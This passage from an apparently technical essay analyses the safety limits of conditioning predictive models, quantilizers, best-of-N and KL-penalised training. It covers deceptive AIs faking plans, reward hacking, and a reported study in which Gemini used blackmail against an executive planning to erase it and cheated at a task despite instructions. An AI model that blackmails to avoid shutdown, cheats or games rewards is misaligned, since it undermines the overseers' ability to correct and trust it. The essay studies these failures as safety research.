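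*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, assuming that harms at different times are independent. If the harm from each step depends only on that step's choice, the average total harm in the example at most doubles. The assumption fails for harms that come from several steps combined, such as a dangerous program that a system writes one harmless-looking line at a time.

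Even when the assumptions hold, someone has to choose q. *Embedded Agency* says that lowering q will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

### The case for conditioning predictors

The bound is only as good as the prior, and Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to trust a prior that comes from a predictive model. In 2023 they called conditioning such models "the safest known way" to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from large language models. They use "conditioning" for any method that yields a conditional version of the base model's distribution, including prompting and fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

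Hubinger and colleagues had two reasons for hope. First, operators can steer a predictor toward many different targets, such as careful human researchers instead of hostile AI systems. Second, prediction is a simple objective, so they think it is the easiest known case of inner alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the objective used to train it. A model that only predicts also has no incentive to take over the world's computers to improve its predictions, unless it is predicting an agent that would do so.

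In the intended use, an operator might condition the model on a researcher starting a project, then have it predict what an observer would see a year later. A good prediction would have to contain the year's research. Operators could repeat such predictions to carry out a long research process in which no single step goes far beyond human ability.

This argument gives less support to planning by conditioning on a desired state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues accept that direct planning with a predictive model would probably require some access to what the model knows beyond its predicted observations. Otherwise, a planner that chose the action predicted to produce the largest number of happy people might produce people who only look happy on camera. They also warn that if all we know about a model is that it learned to predict, we can't safely do anything with it, because it could behave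 arbitrarily outside its training distribution. They describe other "potentially fatal" problems, especially when the model predicts the output of other AI systems.

### Power against safety

Jermyn is the second author of that paper but, in the post on quantilizers, is doubtful about adding selection to a generative model. A single sample from a model prompted to write as a good person should be about as safe and as capable as a good person. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, since both are improbable under the base distribution.

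Selecting the best of many samples raises the chance that the text came from a simulated biologist more capable than any living one, or from an ordinary biologist on the best day of their career. It also raises the chance that the text came from a simulated AI pretending to be a good biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

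Jermyn also considers the method inefficient, since even a million samples provide only about 20 bits of optimization. A larger model or longer training would probably improve performance more efficiently.

The tradeoff applies to the guarantee, which weakens by a factor of two with each bit of optimization. The actual risk rises only if dangerous plans pass the checker more often than other plans do. For a modest task they may not, and a checker that rejects most dangerous plans could lower the risk. The objection is strongest for goals that a hostile AI would achieve more easily than a person would.

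Taylor proposed targeted impact as a way around the tradeoff. It requires a quantilizer to have a low impact only in a chosen domain. Jermyn couldn't see how this differed from ordinary quantilization and asked for an explanation, but the replies discussed other points.

One commenter answered that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than non-generative models, not safer than the generative models they sample from. They are useful when the training distribution is safe and light filtering is enough. In the sabotage example, a maximizer will choose the sabotaged plan every time if it scores even slightly higher than the honest one, while conditioning on success will choose it about once in a thousand times.

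The same commenter was less worried about the statistical tradeoff than about the possibility that the training distribution was already unsafe, and suggested training a student model on the filtered outputs to reduce the compute needed for sampling. Another proposed feeding a model's outputs back into its training, so that the model's fairly good biology research would gradually get better. This did little to reassure Jermyn, because a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous AI. The probability-ratio bound supports this concern, since retraining a model twenty times on the best half of its outputs can multiply a disaster's probability by 2^20, about as much as selecting the best one in a million outputs once.

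### Tests and newer versions

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with deliberately flawed scores. One rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for reaching the finish line, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward instead of for moving. The third used a pinball game's normal score but secretly penalized a trick that trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate the human demonstrations with the highest scores.

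Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three environments, and the quantilizers outperformed it each time. Compared with simply imitating all the demonstrations, the quantilizer that imitated the top 1% did much better with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two environments. One of those was pinball, the only environment where the theory offered a guarantee, so the results don't follow the theory closely. This may be partly because the quantilizers only approximated the ideal distribution.

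Researchers have more recently studied a similar problem in best-of-N, where the hidden cost is an error in the reward model. If we treat the size of the error as the cost, the theorem implies that 10 bits of conditioning can make the average error up to 1,024 times as large. Even a checker that wrongly passes only one failed twenty-step plan in a million may not be accurate enough, because about half of the plans it accepts will be failures.

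*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that best-of-N leads to reward hacking when N is large, picking outputs that score well but aren't good. It proposes a more cautious form of rejection sampling whose performance doesn't get worse as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, past which more selection distorts the output without improving its true reward. Under the paper's assumptions, true reward has a single peak as selection increases, which makes the best stopping point easier to find.

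Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often an output beats one from the base model. By this standard, best-of-N is optimal with the right N, but it can still suffer from reward hacking if N is too large. To prevent this, they penalize a policy for any probability it gives an output beyond M times the base model's probability for that output. A quantilizer with q = 1/M would incur no penalty. They prove that with a suitable penalty, performance doesn't decline as N grows.

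*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent relative of quantilization, chooses the cap from data. The method takes a safe policy, an optimized policy and a tolerated rate of violations. It limits the optimized policy's probability for each action to β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. To choose β, it reweights past results from the safe policy to estimate the violation rate at each setting. It increases β from the most cautious setting and stops before the estimate exceeds the tolerance. The paper proves that the average violation rate then stays within the tolerance plus a margin, which depends on how much a single data point can change the choice of β.

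In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic test based on the design of biological molecules. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon violated the constraints. The cap controlled this rate. Tolerances above 60% also slightly improved the results, because the model wasted fewer attempts on impossible sequences.

Violations in this experiment were common and harmless, so there was plenty of data on them. Rare disasters are much harder to measure. The method conservatively assumes the worst possible result for the next, untested action, so with n equally weighted past results it can't guarantee a violation rate below about 1 in n + 1. Guaranteeing a rate of one in a billion would take about a billion past results, even if none of them was a disaster.

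## The case that improbable requests bring out dangerous or false predictions

The ratio bound limits how much conditioning can raise the chance of a disaster, but it doesn't determine which route to a goal becomes most likely. If the intended route is improbable enough, most of the posterior probability goes to something else, such as an accident, fraud, fiction or a mistake in the model. This is the main argument against using conditioning for ambitious goals.

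### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. It contains a time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs. If the user asks for heads and then flips a coin, the coin always lands heads. In effect, the pump does rejection sampling on the real world. If the user asks for something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down first, because a breakdown is more probable than the outcome.

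The user can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. With a 99% chance of a reset after heads and 1% after tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. This is a graded form of conditioning, like the tilted distribution.

In the story, the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't process English, so the user identifies her with a photo and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the building's center. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

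Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a rescue would leave her 30 meters from the center, an explosion would leave her 100 meters away, and each additional 10 meters makes the pump ten times as likely to keep the outcome. The pump is then ten million times as likely to keep the explosion as the rescue. Even if the explosion was originally a million times less likely than the rescue, it is now ten times as likely.

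In the story, simply asking for the woman to be outside the building would have left the odds at a million to one in favor of a rescue. But the request wouldn't help much if no rescuer could reach her. When the user rules out explosions, the woman falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. If the user presses it, the pump almost always resets time. This removes most futures in which an upset user can press the button, but keeps those in which they can't. In the story, a burning beam crushes the user before they reach the button.

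Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. According to a 2024 note, the essay is about how complex human values are and isn't an argument that an AI would be unable to understand them. The pump's arithmetic supports a weaker conclusion than Yudkowsky's, which is that a yes-or-no request is fairly safe when acceptable routes are far more probable than harmful ones and becomes dangerous when they aren't.

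### Competing explanations

The same comparison applies when the routes come from a predictive model. In the twenty-step plan, honest success has a prior probability of 2^-20. Suppose the model also gives a probability of 2^-24 to a hostile AI that would fake success with a plan that passes the check but serves the AI's own ends. Honest success is 16 times as probable as the fake, so the fake has a posterior probability of 1/17.

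If the plan has 28 steps, the probability of honest success falls to 2^-28, but the hostile AI is as probable as before. The fake is now 16 times as probable as honest success and takes 16/17 of the posterior. Each additional step doubles the odds of a fake:

| Prior probability of honest success | Share of the posterior that is fake | Bits of optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 2^-10 | 0.006% | 10.0 |
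| 2^-20 | 5.9% | 19.9 |
| 2^-24 | 50% | 23.0 |
| 2^-28 | 94.1% | 23.9 |
| 2^-40 | 99.998% | 24.0 |

The fake's share equals the ratio bound exactly, because the hostile AI meets every condition. The bits in the last column level off at 24 because the model already has a 24-bit explanation for any success, so more ambitious requests past that point add almost no optimization.

*Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, a post written under Hubinger's mentorship, states that if a condition would come about naturally with probability x, conditioning on it multiplies the odds of a manipulative AI by 1/x. The post uses this rule to compare a simulated plan with other strategies. For example, if the model's prior odds of a manipulative AI are 1 to 1,000 and some other strategy has a 10% chance of working, a condition less probable than about 1 in 9,000 is never worth using, because the simulated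 world would be free of manipulation less than 10% of the time. The post recommends staying well away from this limit, because relying on it would require extraordinary confidence in one's forecasts.

### Predicting other AI systems

Hubinger and colleagues develop this argument for language models. They begin with an article about the future of AI that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had generated. When they asked the model who wrote the article, it answered "an AI writer", though its training to follow instructions may have biased the answer. They consider it fairly safe to predict text by human authors, even unusual ones, but not text by AI systems.

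Better AI systems make the problem worse. An exceptionally strong game of chess was most likely played by exceptional humans in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. A predictor conditioned on such a game would therefore predict a human player in 1990 and a machine in 2022.

The dangerous case is a request for something that people are very unlikely to produce. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a predictive model on a full solution to the AI alignment problem appearing within a year. Human researchers would probably not manage this. It is also improbable, but perhaps less so, that a deceptive AI would publish a false solution to manipulate its readers. If so, a good predictor would output the kind of false solution that such an AI would write.

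This doesn't require the training data to contain any text by a hostile superintelligence. The model only has to assign some probability to such an AI existing, and conditioning on a superhuman achievement raises that probability. The model doesn't have to be superintelligent either. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence. It would be unwise to trust that person's advice, even though their abilities are only human.

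Operators could reduce the chance that somebody builds a hostile AI during the predicted period by adding conditions such as a disaster that destroys chip factories, or a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive. These conditions don't rule out a hostile AI that already exists when the period begins, because it could fake any observation, including news of a war.

If a condition is less probable than the model's credence that such an AI already exists, the output will therefore probably come from the predicted AI. A credence of one in a thousand puts this threshold at about 10 bits, and 99.9% of successes at the twenty-step plan would be fakes. Hubinger and colleagues think the credence could be quite high by the time anyone builds a sufficiently powerful predictor, if only because of uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing.

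Adding a protective condition can even backfire. If the model gives a nuclear war a 1/64 chance, requiring the war reduces the probability of honest success at the twenty-step plan from 2^-20 to 2^-26. A hostile AI that already exists and can fake the war keeps its probability of 2^-24, so its share of the combined probability rises from 1/17 to 4/5. These calculations also depend on the model's probabilities, and a war that seems plausible to the operators could be far below the floor if the model understands international politics better.

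Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the future is safe only if hostile AIs are unlikely to exist in it. Without some remedy, conditioning would therefore work only in worlds that were already going to be safe.

### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to have the model predict a shorter period, which leaves less time for somebody to build a hostile AI. But it also leaves less time for honest research, so the same result becomes less probable. Another is to have the model predict the past, where it would assign a lower probability to superintelligence already existing. This requires either training only on old data, which makes the model less useful, or asking a newer model about a past that contradicts its training data, which it may treat as fiction or as evidence of manipulation.

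A user could divide a long research project into short predictions and put each result into the next prompt. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this makes the prompts increasingly improbable. The second prompt describes a world in which a year of research has appeared overnight, which is less likely than the same research appearing over a year. Eventually the best explanation may be that a predictive model produced the research, and that model could be hostile too.

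They prefer to run separate predictions in parallel, each with a fairly probable condition. The 28-step plan shows the difference, assuming that a checker can judge each half separately. Honest success at 14 steps has a probability of 2^-14, so the posterior probability of the fake is only 1/1,025 for each half. The total risk from two independent requests is about 0.2%. If the first half goes into the prompt for the second, the probability of meeting the combined condition honestly is 2^-28, and the risk returns to 16/17.

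Much research can't be split up this way, and every run adds risk. If each run independently has a probability p of predicting a deceptive AI, operators can expect to encounter one after about 1/p runs, or 17 for the twenty-step plan.

The risk doesn't grow in this way if the runs are correlated. For instance, the model may assign a probability near 0 or 1 to hostile AIs existing, while its operators are unsure. Either every run would be safe or every run would be dangerous, so more runs wouldn't increase the overall risk. Hubinger and colleagues also consider taking a majority vote among similar runs. This works only if a single hostile output does no serious damage before the vote, for example by attacking the computer it runs on.

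The simplest remedy is to ask for less. Operators could make the condition gradually less probable, measure the quality of the results, and stop when it no longer improves. A request that exceeds the model's own abilities makes an AI author more likely without producing better work. Asking for something no conceivable human society could produce essentially guarantees that the model will predict an AI, which limits how much operators can safely ask for. Conditioning can therefore reduce the overall danger from AI only if work within that limit is valuable enough.

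### Conditions that look like fiction, prompts or tests

Most improbable texts have a more ordinary explanation than a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook" could be the title of a serious book or an April Fools' joke. A video that slightly violates the laws of physics probably comes from an animated film, and an implausible document may be a prompt that somebody wrote to get a model's prediction.

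Such explanations can become the most likely long before a hostile AI does. Suppose the model assigns probability 2^-16 to an invented report that the twenty-step plan succeeded. The odds of invention, honest success and a hostile fake are then 256 to 16 to 1. Invention gets about 94% of the posterior, so the model will usually write a plan that merely suits a story. A checker that tries out the plan would reject it, but a prompt that only describes success includes no such check.

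Hubinger and colleagues consider this a minor problem, partly because developers need to solve it anyway to make models useful. Developers could add observations that a joke or story would lack, such as reliable news coverage, or train the model on texts labeled with their dates and web addresses. Solving the problem would still leave the odds between honest success and a hostile fake at 16 to 1.

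They are more doubtful that a model can be kept from recognizing its input as a prompt. Some things are much easier to check than to produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number. A real document from the future might contain such factors, but a person writing a fake one couldn't supply them. They see more hope in a model that can recognize a prompt and still predict what would follow if the condition were true.

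Google's Gemini 3 Pro has sometimes treated true conditions as fictional. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes how the model edited a nonfiction newsletter in November 2025 as though it were fiction. Its visible reasoning placed that date in the future and treated OpenAI's GPT-5 as imaginary. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) reports the same behavior in February 2026. When the model searched for the head of the US Department of War, its reasoning described the accurate results as an alternate reality or satire. It still gave the right answer, as it nearly always did in that author's experience.

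These cases fit the idea that a low prior makes people's input look invented, but they also show that the model was poorly calibrated. A good predictor would assign a high probability to people using it after its training data ends and mentioning events missing from that data. The model gave too little weight to the most ordinary explanation for surprising news, which is that time had passed.

Models also detect other signs that a situation isn't real. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarizes work by Needham and colleagues, who found that models' judgments of whether a scenario is authentic correlate strongly with people's. The signs include technical terms used in evaluations, tools for submitting an answer and unusually formal conversations.

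In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how these readings relate to a Gemini model's behavior, using three sets of artificial scenarios. In one, an AI discovers that an executive who is about to erase it is having an affair, which gives it material for blackmail. In another, the model has 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with hints that are wrong 30% of the time. An honest search may well fail, but the model can open a file that contains the number. The model often cheated, even when the instructions forbade cheating and allowed it to give up.

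A second language model read Gemini's reasoning and recorded how Gemini interpreted its situation. Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation. Overall, its rate of unethical behavior was hardly lower when it recognized that a scenario was artificial. The team chose these scenarios because the behavior in them was striking, and it doesn't claim that Gemini's interpretations caused the behavior. If they did, an improbable condition could make a model's output better or worse, depending on which kind of artificial situation it suggested.

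### Errors in rare regions

A false prediction can also come from an ordinary error. Planning by conditioning relies on P(E | x), the chance that plan x succeeds, and this estimate often comes from a model trained on a limited range of plans. If the estimate is far too high for some unusual plans, conditioning on success will favor them.

Brookes and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, addressed this problem in protein design. They wanted to use a neural network that predicts brightness to find sequences that fluoresce brightly. In a one-dimensional demonstration, they trained a predictor on data from only half of the range. In the other half, its predictions kept rising while the true value fell rapidly to zero, so searching for the highest prediction led to one of the worst designs.

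Their solution was to condition a prior, which was a generative model fitted to the predictor's training sequences. The prior gave a low probability to sequences unlike those, so a design needed both a high predicted brightness and a reasonable prior probability.

Very bright sequences were too rare to sample directly, so the method approached them in stages. It drew samples, set a modest brightness threshold, and trained a new generator to favor samples likely to exceed that threshold. It then raised the threshold and repeated the process. At each stage, it weighted every sample by the ratio of its prior probability to its probability under the current generator, which kept the search from drifting away from the prior.

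Brookes and Listgarten compared this method with seven others in a simulation based on real fluorescence data. A separate statistical model fitted to that data supplied the brightness values treated as true. They trained their predictors on 5,000 sequences from the dimmest fifth, so a successful search had to go beyond anything the predictors had seen. Three of the methods that ignored the prior clearly failed, finding sequences with high predicted brightness but low true brightness. The conditioning method reached the highest true brightness.

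This result supports conditioning over maximizing, but conditioning gives only limited protection. If a predictor is wrongly certain that some designs will succeed, those designs will dominate the selection once the threshold is so high that genuine successes are less probable than those designs. The error has the same effect as the hostile AI in the earlier calculation, even though it involves no deception.

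The prior can also be wrong, since it too is a learned model. Brookes and Listgarten noted that other researchers had found serious faults in some generative models, though they saw no sign of such faults in their own experiments.

### What the argument assumes

The hostile-AI argument assumes that the AI could match any observation with a probability close to one. Hubinger et al. and *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* both state this assumption explicitly. If the probability is lower, the floor falls by the same factor. For the 28-step plan, an AI that would meet the condition in only one of 256 cases has a combined probability of 2^-32 instead of 2^-24, and its share of the posterior drops from 16/17 to 1/17.

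The figure may be lower for many requests, because the AI would have to know that people in other possible worlds run such predictions, guess which conditions they set, and care enough to meet them. The post on strategy suggests that an AI might meet such conditions to spread its influence into those worlds. This motive is plausible if the request is for alignment research that people would use to build an AI, but weaker if it is for a way to reach the airport by noon.

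Conditioning on 30 quantum coin flips all landing heads takes 30 bits, but it doesn't change the odds of a hostile AI that can't interfere with the flips, or of any other disaster independent of them. The number of bits therefore measures the danger only if honest success is hard and faking is easy.

Hubinger and colleagues consider using random numbers to condition on a world in which nobody reads the predictor's output. People in that world would commit to ignoring the output if a random number generator gave a certain result. But observations can't prove that the numbers were random, because the predicted AI might have hacked the generator.

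The argument also assumes that the model reasons like a Bayesian about where its input came from. Experiments with false facts give some reason to doubt this. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model believe 24 false claims. When they put a claim in the prompt, the model often used it in practical tasks but tended to abandon it when challenged. Its internal representations of these claims also differed from its representations of real knowledge. Conditioning would require the model to revise its picture of the world, but the model only went along with the claim.

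Training on thousands of invented documents that treated a claim as true worked much better, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The least plausible conditions were the hardest to impose with these methods.

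Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as true. On simple questions, the model acted on new false facts without mentioning the prompt as their source 9% of the time before training and 86% of the time after training on documents about 10,000 other facts. Before training, the model usually attributed such facts to the prompt, and words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in its internal states. These signs of disbelief largely disappeared after training.

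Even then, the model often attributed events after the end of its training data to the prompt, although it had learned nothing that contradicted them. Careful weighing of probabilities can't easily explain this. It suggests that a model can fail to condition on a prompt for reasons other than the prompt's improbability, and that training can partly correct this. But the argument about hostile AIs applies most directly to a model that fully accepts improbable conditions.

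*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* proposes that today's models do something close to the assumed reasoning, inferring which world best fits their situation and then producing whatever belongs in that world. This would explain why Gemini sometimes recognized a safety test and sent the blackmail email anyway, since blackmail suited the story. The proposal fits the Google DeepMind results, but they don't rule out simpler explanations, such as a model focusing too much on solving a puzzle.

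Even a model that reasons this way may have the wrong prior. Its training data contains fiction and speculation about hostile superintelligence but no confirmed cases, so training does little to correct its estimate of how likely such a system is. If the estimate in the twenty-step example were 16 times higher, the share of fakes would rise from 1/17 to one half.

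## Whether a small departure from the prior can still do great harm

The ratio bound covers exact conditioning and quantilizers, which multiply an output's probability by at most 1/P(E) and 1/q respectively. Developers who train language models by reward usually impose a weaker limit, a penalty on the average KL divergence from the base model. This was still the most popular method in 2026, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Under this limit, a policy can make a disaster a billion times more likely while its KL divergence stays close to zero.

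### What an average can hide

Suppose a policy copies the base model in 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the remaining run brings about an event with a prior probability of 2^-40, or about one in a trillion. If q is the event's prior probability and α is the share of runs moved onto it, the KL divergence is very nearly

KL ≈ α × log₂(α/q) + (1 − α) × log₂(1 − α)

The first term is 0.001 × 30, and the second is slightly below zero, so the total is about 0.03 bits. Yet the event is 1.1 billion times as probable as before. Exact conditioning with the same KL divergence would discard only 2% of the prior probability, so it could make the event at most about 2% more likely.

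The gap persists for larger budgets. This table gives the highest probability that the event can reach under each kind of limit:

| Bits allowed | Limit on average KL | Limit on every ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1% | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 | 3% | 1 in 550 billion |
| 10 | 27% | 1 in a billion |
| 20 | 52% | 1 in a million |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

A limit on KL divergence permits these shifts but doesn't cause them. If rewards range from 0 to 1, changing one run in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to the average reward, so training would barely favor the change. The ideal result of training with a KL penalty, the tilted distribution, would then multiply no output's probability by more than e^(1/β). This protection disappears if rewards have no upper limit. It also helps little if the base model gives bad behavior far more probability than the people it imitates would.

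### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies rewards without an upper limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The paper treats the measured reward as the sum of an output's true utility and an error.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, as 1/x³ does. A policy can exploit such a tail by giving a total probability of 10/t to the outputs that score above a high threshold t. Those outputs all score more than t, so they raise the average reward by roughly 10 or more.

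With a threshold of 1,000, the policy produces these outputs 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.22 bits. With a threshold of a million, it produces them once in 100,000 runs, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0004 bits. Higher thresholds make the divergence as small as desired, and replacing 10 with a larger constant makes the average reward as large as desired. In all other runs the policy behaves like the base model, so average true utility hardly changes if utility has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, and they prove that it can occur in language models whose reward depends only on the finished text.

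This can't happen when the measured reward has a light tail, because a fixed KL budget then limits how far the average reward can rise. For example, if the chance of exceeding x is 2^-x, the same method requires nearly 10 bits at any high threshold. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, gradually weakening the KL penalty raises average utility without limit.

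The independence assumption is essential. In one counterexample, true utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and the rest have none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. But the highest measured rewards come almost entirely from near-average outputs with large errors, so selecting for them can't raise average utility by more than one standard deviation.

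Exact conditioning has a similar weakness. If errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavier tail, conditioning on higher and higher measured reward eventually selects for error alone, and average utility returns to its level under the prior despite the many bits of optimization applied. The ratio bound still limits the harm.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most of the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which has light tails, though the larger model's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

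In an automated search for strings that the larger model scored highly, the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model's chance of producing it was about e^-1340. Using that string 1% of the time would be a departure of 19 bits from the chat model and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

These tests suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and other rewards may behave differently. Financial returns, for instance, are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward of a stock-trading system would remove the tail, but the system would then receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

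### Simple behavior in new situations

Even with a well-behaved reward, the base model may be a poor standard for safety. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a base model that imitates people its developers trust. Training teaches the model to give a reasonable probability to whatever those people do, but not to rule out everything they would never do. If the model gives a one-in-a-million chance to an action they would never take, a policy identical to the model has a KL divergence of zero from the model but an infinite KL divergence from the people.

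Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behavior. It gives each explanation a starting weight of 2^-L, where L is the length in bits of a program that implements it. This method, called Solomonoff induction, cannot be run in practice, but it formalizes open-minded reasoning that favors simple explanations.

Suppose an event occurs for the first time. For every program that explains past behavior, a slightly longer one behaves identically until this event and then pursues high reward. The two programs have made the same predictions so far, so past data can't distinguish them. If the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2^-Δ times the weight of the shorter one. A policy that switches to pursuing reward therefore has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator over its remaining lifetime.

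The theorem breaks Δ into four parts:

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

K of an object is the length of the shortest program that computes it. U is the utility function, E is the new event, and ξ is the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The policy has to exceed the utility level v, which can be anything below the best achievable expected utility. The constant d covers the code for a search through possible plans. If the goal and the event are simple, near-optimal behavior therefore requires only a small departure from the prior, however long the behavior continues.

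More training data hardly helps. As data accumulates, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes more complex, so the switch requires a larger departure from the prior. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

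The theorem shows only that a policy can pursue high reward while departing little from the prior. This is dangerous only if the utility function is also flawed enough that nearly maximizing it does harm. Capping the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the imitator's could keep the switch to reward-seeking rare, but the trusted people being imitated might never have made that switch at all.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation, while the unmodified base model played the student. The teacher's reward was how positive the student's replies were, which another model scored from 0 to 1. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the policy's design kept its total KL divergence within a budget of 10 or 20 nats, which is about 14 or 29 bits.

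With the larger budget, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also fell silent, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The policy used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern and needed very little to continue it. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. The policy with the smaller budget used nearly all of it moving toward silence and partly succeeded.

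GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the base model's teaching better in 88.7% of comparisons with the larger-budget policy and 84.7% of comparisons with the smaller-budget one. Cohen and colleagues thought it implausible that even one in 22,000 training conversations had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, the smaller-budget policy was farther from real conversations than one would expect from its 10-nat budget.

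Longer conversations with the same total budget allowed less KL divergence per token, but silence was about as common as in shorter conversations with the smaller budget and more common with the larger one. This is why Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking total KL divergence instead of the average per token. If Δ were 40 bits, a switch that lasted a million tokens would average only 0.00004 bits per token.

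The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Silence was simple and probably earned close to the maximum reward, but its simplicity didn't result from its being optimal. The results do show that a policy can depart only modestly from a predictive model and still adopt a simple behavior that people would rarely choose.

### Equal KL, different results

Experiments had already shown that equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal results. In their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized a language model against those smaller models, and measured the "gold" reward given by the large one.

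Gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and with constants α and β fitted to each method, the curves were

Best-of-N: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

For best-of-N, performance peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls below the base model's past twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this curve to data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

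Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. When they compared the methods by measured reward instead, the results looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. They concluded that KL divergence isn't suitable for comparing how much different methods optimize. Some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting any reward, while a very small, well-targeted change can alter behavior substantially.

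"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" found that adding a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early, and that it didn't improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence. The paper cautions that this finding might depend on its training settings.

These results also show that capping the probability ratio may not prevent harm. Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as probable, because the output has to appear among the N samples, yet gold reward still fell once N was large enough. Kwa and colleagues suspect the decline came from errors that depend on true utility, since the reward models they tested had light tails.

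*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results, with GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward.

Gao and colleagues hadn't found a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the greatest possible gain is roughly

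σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(pM)})

K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons in the preference data, and p is the share of those comparisons relevant to a given prompt. Under the first limit, 20 bits can raise the average by at most 5.3 standard deviations. Under the second, increasing the KL divergence beyond about ln(pM) doesn't help, so each additional bit of useful optimization requires twice as much preference data.

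To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For both best-of-N and exponential tilting, the peak gold reward closely followed the square root of the logarithm of M, although a plain logarithm fitted about equally well for the smallest reward model. The researchers only reweighted or selected existing samples and didn't train any policies. Their bell-curve assumption also excludes heavy tails.

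The curves suggest that a moderate amount of optimization is best, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of this. Under certain conditions, fully optimizing a fixed reward for outcomes leads to catastrophe unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. Yet even with little information, some reward and some strength of KL penalty will give better results than the uninformed baseline. This theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, does not provide a way to find that reward or penalty.

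### Stricter limits and more cautious rewards

One alternative is to penalize the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratios themselves instead of their logarithms:

χ² = Σ new(x) × [ new(x) / prior(x) ] − 1

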